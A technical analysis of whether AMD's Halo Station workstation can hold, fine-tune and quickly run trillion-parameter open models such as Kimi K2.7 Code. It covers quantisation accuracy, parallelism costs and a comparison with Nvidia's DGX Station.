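Four cards are enough for one or two people to use Kimi K2.7 Code. But a hundred agents with 40,000 tokens each would need 281 GB for the cache, even with its compact format and no duplication.

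### Other open models

Kimi K2.7 Code is no longer among the largest open-weight models. The table lists six models that a buyer in late 2026 might consider. Sizes marked with an asterisk are calculated from parameter counts, so the real files may be somewhat larger.

| Model | Total parameters (active) | Weight files | Where those files fit | Where an MXFP4 version fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 159 GB, 4-bit | Two cards | Two cards |
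| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion (17 billion) | 794 GB*, 16-bit | Only with DDR5 | Two cards (211 GB*) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 748 billion (up to 16 billion) | 511 GB, mixed 4-bit and 8-bit | Four cards | Experts already in MXFP4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | 753 GB*, 8-bit | Only with DDR5 | Four cards (400 GB*) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 595 GB, mostly 4-bit | Only with DDR5, in practice | Four cards, tightly (550–563 GB*) |
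| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,490 GB*, 4-bit | Only with DDR5 | Only with DDR5 |

The figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash come from *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A8 FP8*, a recipe for running a 4-bit version of the model. SemiAnalysis gives the parameter count for GLM-5.3, and the 8-bit label comes from *GLM 5.3*, the download page of its developer, Z.ai. Even the two-card prototype could run some capable models. Qwen3.5, for example, would leave it about 77 GB for caches and working space.

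The last row is awkward for AMD, which advertises the Halo Station for "the most complex models available today—and tomorrow". Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, more than five weeks before the Berlin keynote. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time and that Alibaba planned to release one with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba's model would take up 1,275 GB in MXFP4. In November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters as K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Later that month, People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called K3.1 Pro the largest open-source model in the world.

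K3.1 Pro would have to average less than 1.7 bits per weight to fit in 576 GB, which no ordinary compression would achieve. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is an unusually compressed version of K3, with experts at 2.5 bits, and it still needs a server with eight Nvidia H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, although that advice is for companies serving many customers at once.

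A Halo Station with 2 TB of DDR5 could hold K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, but over 900 GB of the model would have to sit in that slower memory, which would greatly reduce its speed. At 8 bits the model would need 2,800 GB, more than all the memory in the machine. 问舟 (2026) estimates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the 16-bit version would be about 5.6 TB.

How much an owner loses by using a smaller model depends on the model. K2.7 Code barely fits, and its successor, Kimi K3, doesn't. Moonshot reports scores of 53.6 for K2.7 Code and 77.8 for K3 on Program Bench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. But SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 scored level with K3 in August 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, and in MXFP4 it would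 leave around 176 GB of HBM free. It looks like a better choice than a trillion-parameter model for a buyer who wants the best answers from four cards.

Moonshot has since moved ahead again with K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training after the initial phase. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at a command line. DeepSeek reports 42.3% for the October version of V4.1 Flash, the model in the table that best fits four cards as published.

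DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does suit the Halo Station in other ways, and is a rare case of a model whose design matches AMD's two separate kinds of memory. About 197 billion of its parameters are in two lookup tables, which DeepSeek calls Engram memory. The model uses short runs of two to four tokens to find the right entries, so it reads only a few rows of the tables for each token, and slow memory is good enough for that. vLLM can keep the tables in system memory without changing the output, which leaves about 314 GB for the accelerators.

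Its cache is also tiny. DeepSeek puts it at 890 bytes per token, so the engineer's report would take up about 36 MB, compared with 2.8 GB for Kimi K2.7 Code. On four H200s, which have 141 GB each, vLLM's developers report enough free memory for about 20 million tokens of cache with the Engram tables moved out, or 500 conversations of 40,000 tokens each. The MI350P has slightly more memory than the H200, so a four-card Halo Station should have room for hundreds of agents using this model, though it may not be able to serve them all at a tolerable speed.

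Two cards would not be enough. With the tables in system memory, each card would still need about 145 binary gigabytes for weights, and an MI350P has 144. vLLM's developers couldn't start the model even on two MI300Xs, an older AMD accelerator with 192 binary gigabytes each. Their figures imply that working space took up roughly another 40 binary gigabytes on each card. They had configured the model for conversations of a million tokens, and shorter limits should reduce that overhead. Still, their result suggests that working space could quickly fill the 11 GB that a trillion MXFP4 weights would leave free on each card.

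### What 4-bit storage costs in accuracy

In both MXFP4 and NVFP4, a 4-bit number can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. The software multiplies it by the block's scale to recover the weight. In MXFP4 the scale has to be a power of two. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.07 and the scale is 1/64. The weight is 4.48 times the scale, which rounds to 4, so the software recovers 0.0625, an error of 11%. NVFP4 allows finer scales, so the software can pick one close to 0.07 ÷ 6 and recover the largest weight almost exactly. NVFP4's smaller blocks also help, because one unusually large weight makes the scale too coarse for only 15 other weights instead of 31.

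Many of these errors cancel out because a model adds up thousands of weights at a time. AMD compared Qwen3.5 397B at 16 bits with a version that has its experts in MXFP4 and its attention layers at 8 bits. On GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school mathematics problems, the score fell from 97.71% to 97.24%, according to AMD's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B MXFP4 AttnFP8 V2*. That is about six more wrong answers. GSM8K is so easy for current models that it probably wouldn't show damage to harder skills.

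AMD found similar drops for its conversions of Kimi K2.7 Code, from 95.07% to 94.80%, and of K3, from 96.82% to 96.36% (*Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*). But Moonshot's originals already store most of their weights at 4 bits, so these comparisons mainly measure the loss from a second conversion.

Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.7-Code-NVFP4* (2026) has the same limitation but uses harder tests. Nvidia converted Kimi K2.7 Code from INT4 to NVFP4 and ran both versions on five benchmarks:

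| Benchmark | What it tests | Original (INT4) | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service with tools | 88.3 | 91.4 |
| AA-LCR | Use of long documents | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a command line | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 74.1 | 74.3 |

The converted model scored higher on four of the five tests. Rounding the weights a second time can't have made it three points better at customer service, so that gain is probably chance. If chance can add three points, it can also hide a loss of one or two. The results rule out a severe loss from the conversion, but they can't show that there was none.

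Conversion sometimes reduces a model's accuracy. Red Hat AI converted DeepSeek V4 Flash to NVFP4 and got 91.0% on GSM8K. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4-FP8*, it calls the loss of accuracy noticeable and attributes it to DeepSeek's earlier quantization of the model and to differences between the two 4-bit formats. It says a more careful method could recover some of the loss. Halo Station owners would face the same risk in the other direction when converting INT4 or NVFP4 models to MXFP4.

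The safest option is a model whose developer trained it for 4 bits. Moonshot simulated MXFP4 rounding from the start of K3's fine-tuning so that the weights could adjust to it. There is no better 16-bit version of such a model for the owner to give up. GLM-5.3 is a less certain choice because Z.ai publishes it at 8 bits, so the owner would have to rely on someone's conversion to 4 bits. Anyone planning to use it for serious work should first compare the two versions on their own tasks, perhaps by renting a server for a day to run the original.

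### How much a Halo Station could train

AMD advertises the machine for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, such as a company's documents or code. Fine-tuning needs far more memory than inference because the software has to store several numbers for each weight in addition to the weight itself.

In a common recipe, the weight takes up 2 bytes and so does its gradient, the number that tells the software which way to change it. The software also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, since many changes are too small to register in 16 bits. Then the optimizer, the part that decides how big each change should be, keeps two running averages of past gradients at 4 bytes each. The total is

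2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter,

compared with about half a byte for inference in MXFP4. Mixture-of-experts models get no discount for having few active parameters, because over many examples the training changes all of the experts.

To save memory, many people use a method called LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, often less than 1% of the total. Only the added weights need gradients and running averages. The original weights don't change, so they can be stored at 16 bits or, in a variant called QLoRA, at 4 bits.

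| Method | Bytes per original parameter | Limit with two cards | Limit with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 18 billion | 36 billion |
| LoRA, 16-bit original | 2 | 144 billion | 288 billion |
| QLoRA, MXFP4 original | 0.53 | 542 billion | 1,084 billion |

These limits leave no room for the added weights or for the intermediate results that training saves for each example, so the practical limits are lower, often much lower with long texts. On four cards, QLoRA would be very tight for a trillion-parameter model but should be comfortable for one with 200 or 300 billion parameters.

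Lilly (2026) writes in *AMD Threadripper Halo Station Packs 96 Zen 5 Cores & 576GB HBM3e* that current high-end workstations can fine-tune models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and that the Halo Station raises this limit significantly. He gives no source for the figure. It can't refer to full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter, which would take 1,120 GB, about twice the HBM in the four-card machine. It is plausible as a limit for LoRA, and by that standard the Halo Station would be a big step up.

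The DDR5 could extend full fine-tuning to larger models. If system memory holds the precise copies and running averages, the cards need only 4 bytes per parameter, which raises their limit to 144 billion parameters. The 2 TB of DDR5 has room for the other 12 bytes per parameter. The processor would have to read and rewrite all of that data at every update, which takes about six seconds for a model with 100 billion parameters at the memory's top speed. Some owners might accept the delay, since each update can cover many examples.

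Training a large model from scratch is impractical because it takes too much computation, roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training text. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with the same design as K2.7 Code, by training an existing model on about 15 trillion more tokens. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so this training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Four MI350Ps running at AMD's "delivered" 16-bit rate would need about 32 years to do the same, even if the model fitted in memory. They could train a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in half a day.

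## How fast it could run a large model

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published speed measurements for the Halo Station. But its specifications give upper limits on its speed, and tests of related hardware show how far below such limits real systems run.

For one user, the limit during decode, when the model writes its answer, is

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

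Kimi K2.7 Code, the trillion-parameter model that barely fits on four cards, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. In MXFP4, at 4.25 bits each, those parameters take up 17 GB. One MI350P reads up to 4,000 GB/s, so it could read them about 235 times per second. Four cards together could read them about 940 times per second. How close a user gets to the higher figure depends on how the software divides the model across the cards.

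### Two ways to divide a model

Pipeline parallelism gives each card its own layers. With Kimi's 61 layers, three cards would take 15 each and the fourth would take 16. A token goes through the cards in order, and only one card works on it at any moment, so a single user gets only one card's bandwidth. Reading 17 GB then takes 4.25 milliseconds (ms), which gives the limit of 235 tokens per second. The extra cards make room for a bigger model but don't speed it up for a single user.

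Tensor parallelism divides every layer across all four cards. Each card holds a quarter of each grid of weights, and all four read their quarters at once, which takes 1.06 ms per token. Each card then has only a partial result, so the cards have to add their results together before any can continue. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens twice per layer, once after the attention part and once after the part that contains the experts, according to *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a program for predicting inference speed.

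The limits for several models, before any cost of communication, are:

| Model in MXFP4 | Active parameters | Read per token | Limit with pipeline parallelism | Limit with tensor parallelism on four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 17 billion | 9 GB | 443 tokens/s | 1,770 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 32 billion | 17 GB | 235 tokens/s | 940 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 21 GB | 188 tokens/s | 753 tokens/s |
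| A trillion parameters, all active | 1 trillion | 531 GB | 7.5 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how much AMD's pitch relies on mixture-of-experts models. A trillion-parameter model without that design would be slow even if four cards shared the work perfectly.

Several things lower these limits even before communication is counted. Using AMD's "delivered" bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s per card reduces them by 10%. The precision of the shared parts has a larger effect. For each token, Kimi uses 8 of the 384 experts in each layer, and those account for about 21 billion of its 32 billion active parameters. If the other 11 billion, which are the shared parts, stay at 16 bits, as in Moonshot's own download, the cards have to read about 33 GB per token, and both of Kimi's limits fall by half.

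Long texts also slow decode, because the cards read the KV cache for every new token. The cache for the engineer's 40,000-token report is 2.8 GB, which lowers the pipeline limit from 235 to about 200 tokens per second. Under tensor parallelism, each card reads its own full copy of Kimi's cache, which lowers the limit from 940 to about 570 tokens per second.

### The cost of exchanging partial results

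Tensor parallelism needs two exchanges in each of 61 layers, or 122 for every token. They have to happen one after another because each layer needs the finished result of the one before.

*KernelSight-LM* models the time for one exchange as

fixed delay + 2(P − 1)/P × message size ÷ link bandwidth,

where P is the number of cards. The fraction comes from the usual method of adding up results. Each card first collects one share of the numbers from all the others and adds them, then passes its finished share around. With four cards, each one sends three quarters of the message in the first round and three quarters in the second, so the factor is 1.5. The same formula fits measurements on both PCIe and Nvidia's direct links, called NVLink, with different values for the delay and the bandwidth.

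For one token, Kimi's message is 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 14 kB. Sending one and a half times that over a 64 GB/s PCIe link takes a third of a microsecond. All 122 transfers together take 0.04 milliseconds, which is negligible.

*Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) reports a minimum delay of roughly 100 µs per exchange between pairs of Nvidia RTX A5000 cards. With that delay, 122 exchanges take 12.2 ms, more than ten times as long as reading the weights. The total of 13.3 ms per token allows only 75 tokens per second, less than a third of the pipeline limit.

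That figure probably overstates the problem for the Halo Station. The A5000 is several years old, and the minimum was about the same whether pairs of cards were connected by NVLink or PCIe. Starting each exchange and synchronizing the cards took most of the time, and better software can speed up both.

*Every Microsecond Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such improvements can be. On four directly linked Nvidia GB200 GPUs, a small exchange took 11.0 µs with a standard method in Nvidia's communication library and 2.37 µs with the paper's new code. The new code is faster partly because it removes the pauses, each longer than 1 µs, in which every GPU waits for a signal from all the others. In one version, the receiving GPU fills its buffer with a value that real data should never contain, then checks until that value changes.

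The researchers say most of their techniques would work on other makers' hardware if each GPU can write directly into the others' memory and detect when new data arrives. Nvidia's library supports such access over both PCIe and NVLink, but the researchers tested only NVLink, so the delays they report are a best case for AMD's cards. The table applies each delay to Kimi.

| Delay per exchange | Total for 122 exchanges | Time per token, with reading | Limit for one user |
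|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µs (older cards, PCIe or NVLink) | 12.2 ms | 13.3 ms | 75 tokens/s |
| 26 µs (break-even with pipeline parallelism) | 3.2 ms | 4.25 ms | 235 tokens/s |
| 11.0 µs (GB200, standard method) | 1.3 ms | 2.4 ms | 416 tokens/s |
| 2.37 µs (GB200, new code) | 0.3 ms | 1.35 ms | 740 tokens/s |

By this arithmetic, tensor parallelism is worth using for one person only if AMD's software can complete an exchange over PCIe in less than about 26 µs. AMD has not published the exchange time for the MI350P, which would be more useful to a buyer than the advertised 16.4 TB/s.

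Multiplying the delay by the number of exchanges also rules out tensor parallelism between machines that are far apart. *PipeAxes* (2026) finds that over links with a 30 ms round trip, the exchanges would add 2,160 to 3,840 ms to every token for models with 36 to 64 layers. Pipeline parallelism sends only the results at the boundaries between stages. A four-card machine would need three handovers per token, plus a short message to start the next one, so even a delay of 100 µs would lower Kimi's limit by less than a tenth.

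### Reading a long prompt

During prefill the cards process many tokens together, so there are still 122 exchanges but each message is much larger. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens it is

8,192 tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 117 MB,

or 176 MB per card after the factor of 1.5.

| Kimi with tensor parallelism on four cards | Decode, one token | Prefill, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Message per exchange | 14 kB | 117 MB |
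| Transfer time per exchange | 0.34 µs | 2.75 ms |
| Transfer time for 122 exchanges | 0.04 ms | 336 ms |
| Delays for 122 exchanges, at 100 µs each | 12.2 ms | 12.2 ms |
| Reading weights (decode) or arithmetic (prefill) | 1.1 ms | 57 ms |

The arithmetic figure assumes two operations per active parameter per token at AMD's "delivered" 4-bit rate. It leaves out comparing tokens with one another, which takes modest work at this length but grows with the square of the text's length. Even so, the cards would spend about six times as long sending data as calculating. A faster link would help a lot here, but a shorter delay would barely help.

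If the software can't overlap the two, the first word of the answer appears after about 0.4 seconds, which few people would mind. For the engineer's 40,000-token report, the transfers alone take 1.6 seconds. That is tolerable for one question, but an agent that keeps opening new files would face that delay repeatedly.

Pipeline parallelism handles prompts better. The 117 MB moves between cards only three times, which takes 5.5 ms in all. Even if each card processes the whole prompt before the next one starts, the arithmetic takes about 230 ms. With longer prompts, the software can split the text into pieces so that the second card starts on the beginning while the first is still processing the rest.

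These results help settle the disagreement between StorageReview, which considers tensor parallelism over PCIe workable for inference, and ServeTheHome, which prefers to run a separate model on each card. StorageReview is probably right about generating answers (decoding), if the delays are short, while ServeTheHome's doubts apply more to reading prompts. An owner whose agents read long files and write short changes might well choose pipeline parallelism and accept its lower limit on decoding speed.

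### Several users at once

The limits so far are for one user. When the cards generate answers for several people in the same pass, the number of exchanges stays at 122, so the users share the same delays, but the messages get bigger. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives their size as the number of simultaneous users times the model's hidden size, which comes to 128 KB for eight users of a 70-billion-parameter model. Kimi's transfers over PCIe would take as long as the delay only at about 300 users with a delay of 100 µs, or about 30 users with a delay of 10 µs.

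Pipeline parallelism also improves with more users, because the software can split them into four groups and keep each card busy with a different one. Each user's limit is still 235 tokens per second, but the machine's total can approach 940 with only four users.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less than other models from serving several users in one pass, because different users' tokens need different experts. If the choices were random, four users would need about 31 of the 384 experts in each layer, 32 users would need about 188, and 128 users would need about 358. A pass for 128 users would therefore read nearly the whole model. At 16 TB/s, that would take about 32 ms, so each user could get at most 31 tokens per second, or about 4,000 per second across all users.

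The four-card Halo Station would run out of memory long before that. With Kimi split across the cards with tensor parallelism, it has room for only about ten conversations of 9,000 tokens each.

Expert parallelism is a third way to divide the model. Each card holds whole experts, 96 per layer in Kimi's case, and the cards send each token to the cards that hold its experts, then collect the results. The chips work more efficiently on whole experts than on thin slices of them. With one user, though, the eight chosen experts are seldom spread evenly, two to a card, and the other cards must wait for the busiest one. The method therefore suits many simultaneous users better than one.

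*Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)*, a user's test of four Nvidia workstation cards, reports 1.4 to 2.6 tokens per second with a mixture of tensor and expert parallelism, and calls the result catastrophic on PCIe. Tensor parallelism alone reached 41 tokens per second on the same cards. At 2.6 tokens per second, each token takes 385 ms, which allows several milliseconds for each exchange between cards, far longer than PCIe delays. Other settings in the same test produced garbage or failed to run, so faulty software is a more likely cause than the PCIe slots.

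### When the weights spill into system memory

Suppose all 17 GB of Kimi's active weights were in the DDR5. If the processor did the calculations from its own memory, at 409.6 GB/s, the limit would be

409.6 ÷ 17 = 24 tokens per second.

Doing this work on the CPU takes only about 1.5 trillion operations per second, which its 96 cores should manage. If the software instead sent the weights to the cards, the limit would be just under 4 tokens per second over one PCIe link, or 15 over all four.

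Most owners would put as much of the model as possible in HBM and the rest in DDR5. The total time is the sum of the times for the two parts, so putting even a small part of the model in DDR5 slows it down. The next table assumes pipeline parallelism on the cards.

| Share of each token's weights in DDR5 | Time reading DDR5 | Time reading HBM | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 ms | 235 tokens/s |
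| 10% | 4.2 ms | 3.8 ms | 125 tokens/s |
| 50% | 20.8 ms | 2.1 ms | 44 tokens/s |
| All | 41.5 ms | 0 | 24 tokens/s |

The 50% row roughly describes Kimi on the two-card prototype from Berlin. Putting the attention layers, which every token uses, in HBM and leaving only experts in DDR5 would raise the prototype's limit to about 60 tokens per second. Huynh's claim about trillion-parameter models could therefore be true of the machine beside him on stage, at a usable speed, provided the claim doesn't mean that the whole model fits on the cards.

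Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, is a harder case. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, or 55 GB in MXFP4, and over 60% of the model would have to go in DDR5. If the reads are spread evenly, even the four-card version could write no more than about 11 tokens per second. A person could read along comfortably at that speed, but an agent that writes 50,000 tokens while working on a problem would need well over an hour. (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its lookup tables, escapes most of this penalty.)

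For long prompts, it is better to send the experts to the cards than to run them on the processor. Thousands of tokens use nearly every expert, so the software can send each one once and use it for the whole prompt. With Kimi on two cards, about 275 GB would have to cross two PCIe links, which would take a little over two seconds. The processor would need far longer to do the arithmetic. The links also carry data between the cards, which would compete with the experts for bandwidth.

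### What related hardware has achieved

The only published speed measurements of the MI350P seem to come from Liqid, a company that connects large numbers of cards to one server. EconoTimes' *AMD, Liqid Announce Shared MI350P System for On-Premises AI Research* (2026) reports Liqid's results for a model with about 7 billion parameters, using 4-bit arithmetic and 128 simultaneous requests. One card produced 4,653 tokens per second, ten produced 44,383 and twenty about 89,000. Both multi-card results are about 95% of what perfect scaling would give.

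The test tells a buyer little about large models, since one this small fits on a single card many times over. Each card presumably ran its own copy and had almost nothing to send to the others. It does support AMD's promise of hundreds of agents. If the 128 requests were per card, four cards could serve about 500 conversations at 36 tokens per second each, as long as a small model is good enough for the job. (Liqid also advertises up to 3.7 times the throughput of traditional servers, but according to StorageReview's *Liqid Pools 30 AMD MI350P GPUs in One Server*, its figures for large deployments rest on internal projections.)

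Even in this easy case, the card was far from its memory bandwidth limit. It can read the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in about 1 ms, but each pass took about 28 ms. Reading 128 KV caches may explain some of the difference, depending on how long the texts were.

The closest tests for large models used the MI355X, which belongs to the same family as the MI350P but has twice the memory and bandwidth, a power rating of 1,400 W, and the direct links that the MI350P lacks. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026) and SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* both cover Kimi models with the same design as K2.7 Code, using prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) covers MiniMax M3, another open model, at 8 bits. The setup guide *MI355X · ROCm 7.2 · SGLang v0.5.9* gives a single-user speed for Qwen3.5 397B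 at 16 bits. All the tests used tensor parallelism.

| Model | MI355X accelerators | Simultaneous users | Tokens per second for each user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 series, MXFP4 (July 2026) | 4 | 4 | 116.4 | AMD |
| Kimi K2 series, MXFP4 (July 2026) | 4 | 128 | 19.2 | AMD |
| Kimi K2.5, MXFP4 (March 2026) | 4 | 4 | 76.2 | SemiAnalysis |
| Kimi K2.5, MXFP4 (March 2026) | 8 | 4 | 78.9 | SemiAnalysis |
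| Kimi K2.5, MXFP4 (March 2026) | 8 | 64 | 23.3 | SemiAnalysis |
| MiniMax M3, MXFP8 | 4 | 32 | 45 | vLLM |
| Qwen3.5 397B, 16-bit | 8 | 1 | 53–59 | *MI355X · ROCm 7.2 · SGLang v0.5.9* |

All of these speeds are far below what memory bandwidth would allow. In AMD's best case, with four users, the accelerators should read about 50 to 65 GB per pass. That should take four MI355Xs at most 2 ms, but the pass took 8.6 ms. The Qwen result is about 3% of its theoretical limit.

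SemiAnalysis' March results are the clearest evidence that something other than memory was limiting Kimi's speed. Going from four accelerators to eight doubled the available bandwidth but raised each user's speed by less than 4%. The remaining time is spent exchanging data between accelerators, starting thousands of small calculations, and doing work that doesn't shrink when the software divides it. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* similarly attributes much of the loss from dividing a model to less efficient multiplication on each card and extra scheduling by the processor.

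Software also affected the results more than any difference in hardware did. On 1 March 2026, eight MI355Xs running Kimi generated 6.6 tokens per second for each of four users. By 26 March the same accelerators generated 78.9, mainly because a fix to vLLM let it use AMD's fast attention code when a model was split eight ways. MiniMax M3's output with 32 users tripled after its first working version, and the median wait for the first token fell from 1.46 to 0.67 seconds. A Halo Station could easily be several times slower in its first month than a year later.

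Benchmark speeds can also include prompt tokens as well as the tokens in the model's answers. AMD's headline figure for Kimi is 5,369.6 tokens per second per GPU with 128 users. At 19.2 tokens per second for each user, the four GPUs produce only 614 tokens per second each. The headline figure evidently includes prompt tokens, which outnumber answer tokens eight to one in this test. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* (2026) gives a peak of 4,555 tokens per second per GPU for the larger Kimi K3. Its prices are per million total tokens, so that figure probably includes prompt tokens too.

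### Tests of cards linked only by PCIe

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 is a useful stand-in for the MI350P because it also has no direct links between cards. Its 96 GB of memory is slower, at about 1.8 TB/s. *Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)* reports at most about 41 tokens per second for a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5 397B on four of these cards, and recommends tensor parallelism across all four. *SM120 (RTX PRO 6000) NVFP4 MoE Performance Report* gives 39 tokens per second for the same kind of system with Nvidia's native 4-bit arithmetic.

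That is about 5% of the roughly 750 tokens per second that the cards' memory would allow. PCIe is probably not the only cause, because the eight MI355Xs in the table reached only 53 to 59 tokens per second with the same model, despite their direct links and much faster memory. The MI355Xs had to read 16-bit weights, which offset some of their memory advantage, but neither system came near its memory limit. If PCIe exchanges accounted for all the lost time on the Nvidia cards, each exchange would have taken about 190 µs. The true figure must be lower, since the cards had plenty of other overhead.

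The second of these reports also disputes another user's claim of 130 to 150 tokens per second on four RTX PRO 6000s with modified software. The claim depends on multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and checks them in one pass. This can exceed the decode formula's limit, because the limit applies to passes per second and one pass can produce several tokens. It does not always help, because the drafted tokens may be wrong and may need additional experts. In the first report, it made the RTX PRO 6000 system slower.

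The lack of direct links between GPUs seems to reduce speed more when there are many users. CloudRift's *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* describes a vLLM throughput test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. When a model needed all eight GPUs in a machine, CloudRift split it across them with tensor parallelism. According to Pulsed Media's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)*, eight RTX PRO 6000s reached only about a third of the throughput of eight H100s with NVLink on such models. The H100 also has nearly twice the memory bandwidth, so the lack of links may account for only about half of the gap.

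Google Cloud, which rents out servers with PCIe-only RTX PRO 6000s, says combining partial results is a significant bottleneck and has developed its own software to reduce it. How much direct links help an AMD system depends on how many accelerators share the work. Zyphra, a company that runs models on MI355Xs, explains that each accelerator has a separate link to each of its seven neighbours and reaches its peak of 537.6 GB/s only when all eight take part. A group of four uses three links per accelerator, or about 230 GB/s. That is between three and four times what an MI350P gets from PCIe, so Kimi's transfers for an 8,192-token prompt would take about 90 ms instead of 336 ms.

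AMD's July result for Kimi allows a rough estimate of the four-card Halo Station's speed. Four users with conversations of that length would fit in memory. The pass took 8.6 ms on four MI355Xs, and the MI350P's slower memory would add up to 2 ms. If each exchange between cards took 10 µs longer over PCIe than over AMD's direct links, the pass would take another 1.2 ms, and each user would get about 85 tokens per second. If each exchange took 100 µs longer, each user would get about 45. Both speeds are somewhat optimistic because an MI350P also has half as many compute units as an MI355X.

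At those speeds, a trillion-parameter model would write a 1,000-token answer in 12 to 22 seconds, much faster than most people can read it. A programming agent that writes 50,000 tokens would need 10 to 19 minutes, plus the time it spends reading files and running tests.

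## The comparison with Nvidia's DGX Station

Nvidia's DGX Station has one large GPU, so it loses no time passing partial results between cards. The GPU, a Blackwell Ultra B300, has 252 GB of HBM and reads it at up to 7.1 TB/s. The CPU, Nvidia's Grace, has 72 Arm cores and 496 GB of LPDDR5X memory with 396 GB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia supplies both chips on a finished motherboard, and companies such as MSI, Dell and HP build the rest of the computer around it.

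The chips communicate over NVLink-C2C, which carries 900 GB/s counting both directions, about seven times as much as a PCIe 5.0 x16 slot. StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review*, a test of MSI's version of the machine, treats coherence as more important than the link's speed. Coherence means that both chips use one set of memory addresses and can read each other's memory directly. On ordinary workstations, including the Halo Station, software usually has to copy data to a card before the card can work on it. Nvidia advertises 748 GB of coherent memory, which is the total for both chips.

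Only a third of the DGX Station's memory is fast HBM. StorageReview measured 6,875 GB/s when the GPU read its own HBM, but 390 GB/s when it read the Grace processor's LPDDR5X. A faster link between the two chips wouldn't help, because the LPDDR5X can't supply more than 396 GB/s. Sending data in both directions at once cut the rate to 253 GB/s or less.

The whole DGX Station runs on 1,600 W, and StorageReview saw the GPU alone draw up to 1,292 W. In North America the machine needs its own 20-amp circuit, like the two-card Halo Station. In Japan, where sockets supply 100 volts, MSI's power supply delivers at most 1,300 W. Buyers who want to use a normal monitor have to add a graphics card, because the built-in video port is only meant for setup. The added card shares the 1,600 W, and Nvidia's software gives that card priority, so the main GPU may have to slow down when both are busy.

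### Where "3.4 times the memory" comes from

The claim that Kelly repeats, that the Halo Station has 3.4 times the memory of a DGX Station, follows from the configurations in AMD's footnote:

(4 × 144 GB + 2,000 GB) ÷ (252 GB + 496 GB) = 2,576 ÷ 748 = 3.4.

The advertised 16.4 TB/s is also a sum, with 4 TB/s from each of the four cards and 0.41 TB/s from the DDR5. The same calculation for the DGX Station gives 7.5 TB/s.

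AMD's arithmetic is correct, but most of the extra memory is slow. The four-card version has 1,828 GB more than the DGX Station, and 1,504 GB of that is DDR5, which is only about 3% faster than Nvidia's LPDDR5X. The bandwidth total is even less useful to a buyer, because a program would get 16.4 TB/s only if all four cards and the processor read their own memory at full speed at once.

Nvidia counted memory this way before AMD did, with its 748 GB figure. The two companies also make similar promises. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a Windows version of the DGX Station, calling it the world's most powerful deskside AI supercomputer and saying it could run models of up to a trillion parameters and hundreds of agents. Even at 4 bits per parameter, about half of a trillion-parameter model would have to be stored in the DGX Station's slower memory. Of the machines compared here, only AMD's four-card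 version could hold the whole model in HBM.

The table lists fast and slow memory separately and adds the two-card prototype. AMD hasn't said how much DDR5 the prototype contained, so the table uses the maximum of 2 TB.

| | DGX Station | Two-card prototype | Four-card version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 252 GB | 288 GB (1.14 times) | 576 GB (2.3 times) |
| HBM bandwidth | 7.1 TB/s | 8 TB/s (1.13 times) | 16 TB/s (2.25 times) |
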